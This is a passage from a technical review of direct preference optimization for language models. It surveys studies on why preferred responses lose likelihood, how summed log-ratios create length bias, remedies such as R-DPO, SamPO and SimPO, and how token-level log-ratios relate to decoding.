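Shi and colleagues tested the assumption behind these remedies on two chat models from Cohere, the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R. They trained the models for up to one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between a pair's log-probabilities once it reaches a set size. Their hinge loss also had a term to keep the preferred response likely. They tried six settings of each loss on UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs.

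At intervals during training, they measured the average log-probability per token of preferred and dispreferred responses in held-out pairs. They also had the model answer 433 private prompts, which included coding, reasoning and closed questions. A reward model scored each answer and one from a competitor, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win probability is the average of $\sigma(r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{competitor}})$, so an answer that scores slightly higher than the competitor's counts for only slightly more than one half.

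Win probability followed a curve when plotted against the likelihood of preferred responses. A quadratic fit had 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. The best checkpoints were often in the middle range for both preferred likelihood and the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses. They didn't have the highest likelihood or the widest gap. Runs with very wide gaps got worse, especially with DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. The results were similar against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with preferred likelihood was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger, and neither was statistically significant.

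They then added an SFT term to DPO, testing four weights for the term and three values of $\beta$. When the term hardly changed the likelihood of preferred responses, it also hardly changed the win probability. The answers could still get worse even when the term raised that likelihood.

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to diversity. Within each method, the runs with lower preferred likelihood produced more varied phrases across prompts, and early in training this variety went with a higher win probability. They also measured entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at the same time as win probability. They interpret this to mean that the model first spreads probability over more of the plausible continuations, and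 that training later lowers the probability of the preferred tokens so much that a few others dominate. Only the later phase resembles the squeezing effect, since probability becomes less concentrated in the early phase.

The hinge loss failed differently, because entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. The model therefore sampled unlikely tokens more often. Such flat distributions can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues suggest watching both entropy and the total probability of the top ten tokens to decide when to stop training.

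The curve is a correlation across checkpoints, and a model with a very high preferred likelihood may simply have had little preference training. A quadratic also can never fit the training points worse than a straight line. The experiments didn't change diversity while holding everything else fixed, and phrase diversity kept growing after DPO's answers started getting worse, so more diversity isn't always better. Still, the position of the best checkpoints is hard to reconcile with a general rule that preferred responses should be as likely as possible.

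### A few tokens can account for the fall

Im and colleagues suggest why a response can lose probability while the model's writing improves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO and compared the log-probability of each response token with its value under the reference model. Most tokens were within 2.5 nats of the reference, but the token that fell furthest in a response was typically down by around 10 nats.

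Suppose the log-probability of one token in a 200-token response falls by 10 nats, while that of each of the other 199 rises by 0.02. The response's log-probability falls by about 6 nats, making it about 400 times less likely, even though nearly every token has become more likely. The large drop in one token may be harmless, or that token may be a "not" on which the whole answer depends. Im and colleagues didn't examine what the model wrote in place of these tokens, so their account is plausible but untested.

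They also compared remedies on three chat models from 2023 and 2024. The chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the test columns show the change in average accuracy, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Training | Mistral-7B chat | Mistral-7B tests | Llama-3.1-8B chat | Llama-3.1-8B tests | OLMo-7B chat | OLMo-7B tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
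| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.8% | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |
| DPO | 23.7% | −2.8 | 21.7% | −3.3 | 9.0% | −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | +3.9 | 4.1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | +0.8 | 15.9% | +1.4 | 4.4% | +1.3 |
| Normalized DPO | 25.5% | −1.0 | 25.0% | +3.0 | 9.9% | +0.7 |

On chat, the SFT term and DPO-Positive did worse than plain DPO with every model. On the tests they did better, except for the SFT term on OLMo. The Llama run with the SFT term is hard to consider a fair trial, because its implicit reward ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, well below chance. The test scores are also weak evidence about writing, because all seven tests are multiple-choice and the standard software scores them by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers.

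The normalized loss did better than DPO in every column and kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant in the Llama run, so that likelihood doesn't have to fall for a model to chat well. This loss also divides log-probabilities by length, but Im and colleagues report that the penalty itself further improved results on AlpacaEval. The same penalty was less successful with SimPO, where it raised test accuracy on Llama but slightly lowered the chat win rate.

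Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, cite Im and colleagues' point that falling likelihood need not mean worse output, and their results support it. They trained CosyVoice, which generates speech as a sequence of tokens, to prefer a stronger synthesizer's speech to its own. DPO lowered the log-probability of the stronger system's speech by 0.32 nats per token, but the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong fell from 3.9% to 3.3% on one test set and from 4.3% to 2.6% on another. A gentler training schedule halved the drop in likelihood but gave higher error rates of 4.3% and 3.5%.

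Preferred responses also became more likely in one experiment while output got worse on the first test set. It used a different speech model, human recordings as the preferred responses, and a loss that scores the two responses separately. The log-probability of the preferred speech rose by 0.14 nats per token. The error rate rose from 9.5% to 11.8% on the first test set but fell from 4.3% to 3.8% on the second. A very large fall in likelihood, however, came with a high error rate. When CosyVoice trained on human recordings with $\beta = 0.01$, DPO lowered their log-probability by 3.5 nats per token, and the error rate on the first set reached 30%.

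### A condition for resisting displacement

The remedies so far add a term or rescale one. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the measure of distance from the reference model. An $f$-divergence generalizes the KL divergence:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

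Here $f$ is a function of $t$, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, with $f(1) = 0$. Setting $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. The derivation of DPO still works for many other choices of $f$, with the derivative $f'(t)$ replacing the log-ratio in the loss.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is the same whether the distance penalty covers all possible responses or only those in the dataset. In the second case, the penalty on a stored response is smallest at the minimum of $f$, which for $t \log t$ is at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every stored one, the optimum gives each stored response at most 37% of its reference probability. In the three-response example, the preferred response could then have a probability of at most 0.11.

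To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such an $f$ displacement-resistant. The condition is necessary, but they don't show that it is sufficient. If the minimum is exactly 1, then by the same argument a stored response can keep its reference probability but doesn't have to.

The researchers' method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, so a response's implicit reward becomes $\beta (\log t)/t$. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to judge its output against the starting model's.

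| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO held up far better than DPO over long training, but it never improved much on the model it started from. After one epoch, the two methods performed about equally on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates of 29.2% and 29.6%. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

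Part of this stability may come from training less. Dividing by $t$ makes the implicit reward very large once a response has become unlikely. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in these experiments, a pair has almost no further effect on SquaredPO once the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by 6 nats and the preferred response's hasn't changed. Under DPO, the same pair keeps 97% of its initial weight. The three-response example also shows why the condition isn't sufficient. At $\beta = 1$, the SquaredPO loss is lower for the model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10 than for the one that gives it 0.657, because the first model makes the dispreferred response even less likely.

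### Large gains from rescuing failed runs

Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes throughout training to keep $a/b$ near $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of their band on a logarithmic scale. In the example with two gradients, the ratio of norms is 1.79. They added reward calibration to seven losses and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback.

On Mistral, the average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO and from 16.5 to 36.3 for a loss called DDRO. For the other five losses, the change was between −0.05 and +0.39 points. On Qwen, the change ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points.

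The two large gains come from runs that had failed without calibration. Both failed runs had the same scores on three benchmarks, including 22.7% on ARC, which has mostly four-option questions. Identical scores near chance suggest that both models always picked the same option. But the failed DPO run still scored 37.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about the same as the runs that hadn't failed. The failure had affected its multiple-choice answers but not its written arithmetic, so the 12-point gain is poor evidence about generated text.

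The chat result is more relevant. Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO had a 70.6% length-controlled win rate against the same model trained with plain DPO. Calibrating a loss that already treated the two responses separately gave a win rate of 51.4% over its uncalibrated version. However, the learning rate for Pythia-2.8B was at least 160 times those for the other models, so plain DPO may have been unusually unstable here.

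In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine an SFT term with a penalty that keeps dispreferred tokens from becoming extremely unlikely. They report that this method scores higher than DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They ran each competing method with fixed settings, so tuning might narrow the difference. Yuan cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO.

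### When few answers are correct

The case for keeping preferred responses likely is strongest where an answer has few good substitutes. In their paper on zeroth-order training, Chen and colleagues cite four studies, including *Smaug*, that found DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning. This harm doesn't by itself show that making preferred responses more likely would repair it, but it makes the remedy more reasonable for these tasks than for chat.

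Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast within one set of models. On two collections of factual questions (3,610 and 7,993 items), accuracy rose with the likelihood of preferred responses, even though win probability was highest at middling likelihoods. The trend was the same when GPT-4o judged the answers, allowing for different wording. This too is a correlation, and the models that recalled more facts may just have changed less during training.

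Reward calibration offers a more controlled test, but it barely changed mathematics scores. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised GSM8K from 34.7% to 35.7% and MATH, a harder collection, from 24.5% to 25.4%, both within one standard error. The training pairs were general chat, so the effect could differ with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, where DPO-Positive has the clearest rationale.

The experiment by Yuan in which the score on one task fell 30 points shows a limit of the SFT term on tasks with a single right answer. The model was trained on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalized DPO plus an SFT term with weight 0.5, and tested on three tasks that required an exact format. Across eight runs, at least 96% of the margin came from suppressing the dispreferred responses.

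| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answer's log-probability, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The SFT term kept up the likelihood of the responses in the training pairs, but the correct answers to the test questions became less likely on all three tasks. The labelling task, which had no examples in the preference data, declined most. Partway through training, the model gave an invalid label for 20% of its questions, often one it had invented from words in the question. That error later became less common, while wrong choices among the valid labels rose to 26%. Missing examples can't fully explain the decline, because extraction was also absent from the preference data and lost almost nothing, while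 tool calls were included and lost only 3.5 points. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so the term may have prevented larger losses.

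## Why the summed score depends on length

DPO's implicit reward adds up one term per token, so a 400-token response has four times as many terms as a 100-token one. People discussing length bias often confuse two effects of summing over tokens.

A response's probability falls with every added token, so a score based on the summed log-probability penalizes long responses. This penalty probably helped push the ranking accuracies of released chat models below 50%.

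Length also affects the log-ratio to the reference model. The reference model also gives the long response a low probability, so dividing by that probability removes the length penalty, and both responses score zero before training. Suppose training then makes every token of both responses more likely by 0.01 nats, or about 1%. The log-ratio becomes 1 nat for the 100-token response and 4 nats for the 400-token one. If the long response is the preferred one, its log-ratio is 3 nats higher, although each of its tokens gained no more than those of the short response. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.554. If the short response is the preferred one, the same change raises the loss to 0.854.

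The summed log-ratio is the average per-token log-ratio multiplied by the number of tokens, so length can raise or lower it. If every token had become 0.01 nats less likely, the long response would score 3 nats lower than the short one. Length can therefore count against a preferred response under DPO, since preferred responses often lose probability during training.

### A tiny change per token can double the output

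The length of a generated response depends on when the model generates the end marker. Suppose a model ends its response with probability 1% at every position, and so writes 100 tokens on average. Training then halves this probability to 0.5%, and the probabilities of all other tokens rise in proportion. The log-probability of each other token rises by about 0.005 nats, while that of the end marker falls by 0.69 nats. The summed log-probability of a stored 400-token response therefore rises by 1.32 nats, and that of a stored 100-token response falls by 0.19. If the long response is the preferred one, the margin between them shifts by 1.51 nats in its favor, and the model now writes 200 tokens on average.

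On a pair of 80 and 76 tokens, the same change creates a lead of only 0.02 nats, which would be hard to detect among the ordinary differences between responses. Real models are far better at predicting when an answer is complete, but they too assign a probability to stopping at every token. A shift that barely changes the scores of stored pairs can therefore greatly change what the model writes.

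### How much longer DPO models write

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured this growth in Pythia 2.8B in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used the HH-RLHF dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries. Raters only slightly favoured longer responses in both datasets. Preferred dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7, while preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and dispreferred ones 35.2.

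After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the dataset, and many fell well outside the dataset's usual range of lengths. The growth was larger at smaller values of $\beta$. The averages understate how much the model could learn about length from the labels, because individual pairs can differ by far more than four tokens. Still, a model that had only learned to match the preferred responses would not have produced answers twice as long.

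Most of the growth in length came early. In a run on the dialogues with $\beta = 0.1$, the answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. Further training increased the length and the KL divergence but did not raise the win rate. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which the judge picks more often, and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers.

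Their remedy, R-DPO, starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Solving for the reward as in the derivation of DPO gives the same expression as before plus $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

The extra term penalizes length, despite its plus sign. Take $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values they used. If the preferred response is 300 tokens longer, the extra term is 3, so the pair starts with a loss of 0.049 and a gradient weight of 0.047. If the preferred response is 300 tokens shorter, the pair starts with a loss of 3.049 and a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as large. In effect, when the longer response is preferred, the extra term accounts for most of the preference, so the model learns little from the pair.

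R-DPO kept answers close to the SFT model's length, and its win rate did not differ significantly from plain DPO's at the same $\beta$. When Park and colleagues compared models that wrote equally long answers, R-DPO with a small $\beta$ beat plain DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ by nearly 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries. After two epochs on the dialogues, R-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

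The gains were smaller in later tests. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tuned R-DPO and DPO for four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it.

### Stored pairs and the model's own answers

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward of their trained models had little or no correlation with length on the stored pairs, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers the models had written themselves. This was true even of the models trained with R-DPO. A check on the stored pairs alone would have missed this length bias.

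They interpret this as a familiar failure of RLHF reward models, which become unreliable on text unlike their training data. But part of the contrast follows from the definition of the implicit reward. When a trained model samples a token, the expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token probabilities, which is never negative. The implicit reward of a response therefore tends to grow as the model writes it, whatever the training data were. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured a divergence of 0.033 nats per token in a DPO model with half a billion parameters. At that rate, the log-ratio would average about 3.3 nats for a 100-token answer and 13.2 for a 400-token answer. In text sampled from the reference model, the expected log-ratio of each token is zero or negative.

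So even a model trained to be brief could show a positive slope on its own answers. The correlation is weak evidence that a model has learned to favor longer answers, much weaker than the doubling of its output length.

The slope still matters if someone uses the implicit reward to choose training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO model write several answers to each prompt, then paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The highest-reward answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-reward ones, although the model's original training pairs had almost no length bias. Another round of DPO on such pairs would teach the model to write even longer answers. Subtracting 0.023 per character from the implicit reward before ranking the answers changed the average difference to −21 characters.

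In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that indicates biased labels can't explain everything. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always the longer one in the first set and always the shorter one in the second. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each set with either DPO or their own loss, SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each response. The table shows the average over five benchmarks and the score on one of them, IFEval.

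| Training | Average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.7 | 37.2 |
| DPO, preferred response longer | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| SamPO, preferred response longer | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| DPO, preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| SamPO, preferred response shorter | 49.7 | 33.9 |

Within each set, both losses used the same pairs and labels, so the collapse in the fourth row comes from how DPO handles them. These are benchmark scores, not output lengths, so they show that summing over unequal numbers of tokens can badly damage a model, but not that it makes the model verbose.

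### Counting equally many tokens

SamPO keeps the labels but changes how the log-ratios are summed. If the two responses have 400 and 100 tokens, it draws 100 positions at random from the longer one and adds up the log-ratios at only those positions. Each token is still conditioned on all the text before it. In the example where every token gains 0.01 nats, both responses now score 1 nat.

Lu and colleagues attribute verbosity to DPO overestimating the reward of long preferred responses, which they say makes those responses contribute more to the gradient. Longer responses do contribute more token gradients, but overestimating their reward has the opposite effect, because a larger margin reduces the pair's weight in the DPO loss.

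They also tried averaging the log-ratios of each response and multiplying both averages by the mean length of the two responses, which is 250 tokens here. They prefer sampling because averaging discards the variation among tokens. But SamPO's sum is, on average, the mean log-ratio multiplied by the length of the shorter response. The two methods differ in this multiplier and in the random noise that sampling adds, so it is unclear what makes sampling better.

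Neither method removes the incentive in the example with the end marker. The table shows the 400-token response's lead over the 100-token one, in nats.

| Score | Every token gains 0.01 nats | Chance of stopping halves |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | 3.00 | 1.51 |
| Sampled tokens (SamPO), on average | 0 | 0.52 |
| Average log-ratio times 250 | 0 | 1.31 |

The end marker is the only token that loses probability when the model becomes less likely to stop. It is one of 100 tokens in the short response and one of 400 in the long one, so averaging dilutes its loss more in the long response. Correcting for the number of terms therefore doesn't necessarily remove the model's length bias.

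SamPO produced shorter answers than DPO in some experiments but not all. On Tulu 2 13B, AlpacaEval answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, and SamPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (17.6% against 15.0%). The averaging variant's answers were shorter, at 283 tokens, but its win rate was lower, at 14.5%. With Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's 250. On the Reddit summaries, however, SamPO averaged 70 tokens and DPO 54. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers barely lengthened under DPO, from 421 tokens to 422, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the extensive preference training the model had already received.

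### SimPO and the average log-probability

SimPO goes further and drops the reference model. Its implicit reward, $u(y)$, is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, typically between 0.5 and 1.5 with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5.

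Meng and colleagues argue that DPO optimizes the wrong quantity because its reward depends on a reference model, which isn't used when generating text. They trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that, in almost half of the training pairs its implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability per token. SimPO uses that average as its reward, so the two rankings always agree.

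The argument for SimPO depends on the claim that average log-probability approximately guides generation. Some beam-search decoders do rank candidates this way, but ordinary sampling never computes an average. Suppose response A has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 each and response B has 20 tokens with probability 0.6 each. B has the higher average log-probability, but sampling produces A about 27 times as often, because $0.5^{10}$ is about 27 times $0.6^{20}$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues' doubt about how to sample from length-normalized probabilities therefore applies to SimPO too. SimPO's reward matches average log-probability, but it still doesn't match how likely the model is to sample a response.

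SimPO nevertheless achieved length-controlled win rates 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO's in tests by Meng and colleagues. It differs from DPO by averaging the score over length, dropping the reference model and adding a target margin, $\gamma$, so the gain can't be credited to averaging alone. As $\gamma$ increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the win rate of the generated responses rose and then fell.

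Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on a Mistral-7B base model and from 32.1% to 19.1% on the chat version, and the models wrote long, repetitive text. This is weaker evidence for normalizing DPO, because SimPO without normalization compares raw log-probabilities, with no reference model. If every token has probability 0.7, a 400-token preferred response starts 107 nats behind a 100-token rejected one, and the loss pushes the model to make long text far more probable to close that gap. In DPO, the reference model already removes this initial gap.

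Their measurements also show that a stronger correlation between score and length does not always mean longer outputs. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. Yet the DPO models' answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

Length normalization can also make responses too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with SimPO, its answers averaged 15 tokens. Where a preferred response promised to send some links, the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, where SimPO also produced shorter outputs than DPO, it won only 33% of the time.

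### Conflicting results in 2026

Ferrara and colleagues compared several of these corrections on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by 227 people. Long responses, defined as those with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair, won about 73% of the time. Their own method, BA-DPO, adds a bonus to the margin when the preferred response is the long one and subtracts the same amount when it is the short one. BA-DPO learns the size of the bonus during training, whereas R-DPO fixes an amount per token in advance.

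The table gives the average length of generated answers, in tokens, for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The "gap" is reward accuracy on held-out pairs that differ in length minus reward accuracy on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the implicit reward uses length to predict the labels.

| Method | Length, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Length, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
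| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.10 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bonus | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers and 68 to the larger one's. SamPO made the smaller model's answers longer still, while the larger model's answers were not clearly different in length from those under DPO, given the spread between training runs. These results contradict those on Tulu 2 but not those on Reddit summaries. SamPO may lengthen answers because its margins are smaller for the same change in the model, so pairs keep their weight for longer and training changes the model more. Consistent with this, the KL divergence per token was higher under SamPO than under DPO for both models.

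R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but its gap turned negative. R-DPO assumes that the labels reflect the log-ratio plus a bonus for length, so the log-ratio alone should predict the labels less well when length differs. The model also still wrote slightly more than the reference model. Ferrara and colleagues' conclusion that R-DPO overshot and now prefers short responses is therefore too strong. R-DPO's weakness is that its results depend heavily on $\alpha$. These results use 0.005 because the smaller model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens with the published value of 0.02.

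The collapsed model also used Markdown formatting in 70% of its answers, compared with 62% under DPO. Raters favoured formatting about as much as length, so penalising length may have pushed the model towards formatting instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

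| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the model's answers, but the model became more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization increased confidence instead of length, because reward models also score confidence highly. The shorter answers may have reduced accuracy directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

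Lamparth and colleagues also found length bias that survived a correction. A published method for removing length from reward scores cut the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models then gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, all five gave higher scores to longer answers after the correction. These were separate reward models, not DPO's implicit reward, but the problem resembles the one with stored pairs. A correction that looks successful on one collection of text can fail on the text that matters for training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection can rule this out, and recommend also measuring length, confidence and flattery in the optimized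 model's outputs.

In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without length normalization and found that normalization had mixed effects. Their loss is a version of DPO that gives more weight to the tokens a model attends to when it judges the two responses.

| Benchmark | Without normalization | With normalization |
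|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |

Dividing by length also shrinks the margin, which has the same effect as reducing $\beta$. Huang and colleagues therefore raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0. The training responses averaged about 360 tokens, and 0.005 × 360 is 1.8, so this roughly restores the original scale, and a weak $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the result. Huang and colleagues suggest that normalization makes the model maximize reward per token instead of total reward. Shorter answers could also explain why only the length-controlled score rose, since it is the only score that corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The loss also differs from plain DPO, so the result may not carry over.

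Developers still use length-normalized DPO. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes Violetto, a mathematics model with one billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained it with one epoch of DPO (140 updates of 128 pairs each, with $\beta = 5$). They averaged the log-ratios over tokens to keep the training signal from favouring longer or shorter responses. Qwen3-32B had generated the preferred solutions, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B had generated the dispreferred ones.

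The model's solutions nevertheless became longer on all seven benchmarks, by 19% to 59%. On AIME 2026, a competition for school students, the average rose from 24,219 to 32,800 tokens. The growth might have been greater without normalization, but there was no such run to compare. Averaging also can't stop a model from learning to write longer solutions from the content of the preferred ones, for example by copying a habit of checking each step.

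Accuracy rose on three benchmarks and fell on four. The added length may explain part of the fall, because the accuracy tests cut off responses at 61,440 tokens. On a set of research-level problems, where accuracy dropped from 20.1% to 15.4%, the average solution grew from 40,908 to 65,128 tokens when the model was given enough tokens to finish.

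## Changing the decoder while the trained model stays fixed

The remedies so far changed the training, which changed both the model's scores on stored pairs and the text it generates. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and change only the decoder, so that any difference in the text comes from decoding. To choose a decoder, they need some idea of what a DPO model's probability for a single token means, even though training scored only whole responses.

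### What one token's probability means

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and choosing the token $y_t$ leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, the same text with that token appended. Suppose $\pi^*$ is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective and the reward arrives when the response ends. The value of a state is then

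$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

This is a kind of average reward over the ways the reference model might finish the text, with extra weight on high rewards. The optimal model's probability for the next token satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The log-ratio of a token therefore measures how much the token raises the value of the partial response, a quantity called the advantage in reinforcement learning. At $\beta = 0.1$, a token that raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6 is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the reference model. The logits, multiplied by $\beta$, equal $V(s_{t+1}) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ plus a constant shared by all tokens. This sum is the Q-value in the paper's title.

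Adding up the token equations over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the reward equation from the derivation of DPO, with $V(x)$ in place of $\beta \log Z(x)$:

$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - V(x)$$

The most likely response under $\pi^*$ is therefore the one with the highest reward after adding a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. This bonus can outweigh the reward, as it can with misranked pairs.

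All this holds for the exact optimum and assumes Bradley–Terry preferences between complete responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so a model can always be interpreted this way, but raters may not share that reward.

The loss constrains that reward only loosely, because it depends on the sum of a response's log-ratios and not on each token's value. If the log-ratios of a two-token response must sum to 1 nat, the tokens can contribute 0.5 each, or 3 and −2, at the same loss. Labels on every possible response would determine each token's contribution, since the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1, but labels on a few stored responses aren't enough.

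Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the consequence with Qwen3-0.6B in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in a solution, a DPO model's log-ratios scored 27.8, against 39.1 for a model trained to score every partial solution. The gap was much smaller when the two models were used to pick the best of several complete solutions, at 25.1% against 28.1%.

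Results from individual examples are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The DPO model's log-ratios stood out at both errors and were about the same elsewhere. In an example from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO gave lower rewards to several wrong tokens but nearly uniform rewards to the rest.

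### Five beams help, more beams hurt

Beam search looks for a likely response by keeping several partial responses at once. With a width of five, at each step it extends five partial responses with possible next tokens, adds each new token's log-probability to the response's total, and keeps the five with the highest totals. At the end it returns the one with the highest total. In the first section's example, a beam of width two would have kept both A and B and found the likelier response that greedy decoding missed.

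Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search on Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries at three values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to rate longer summaries higher.

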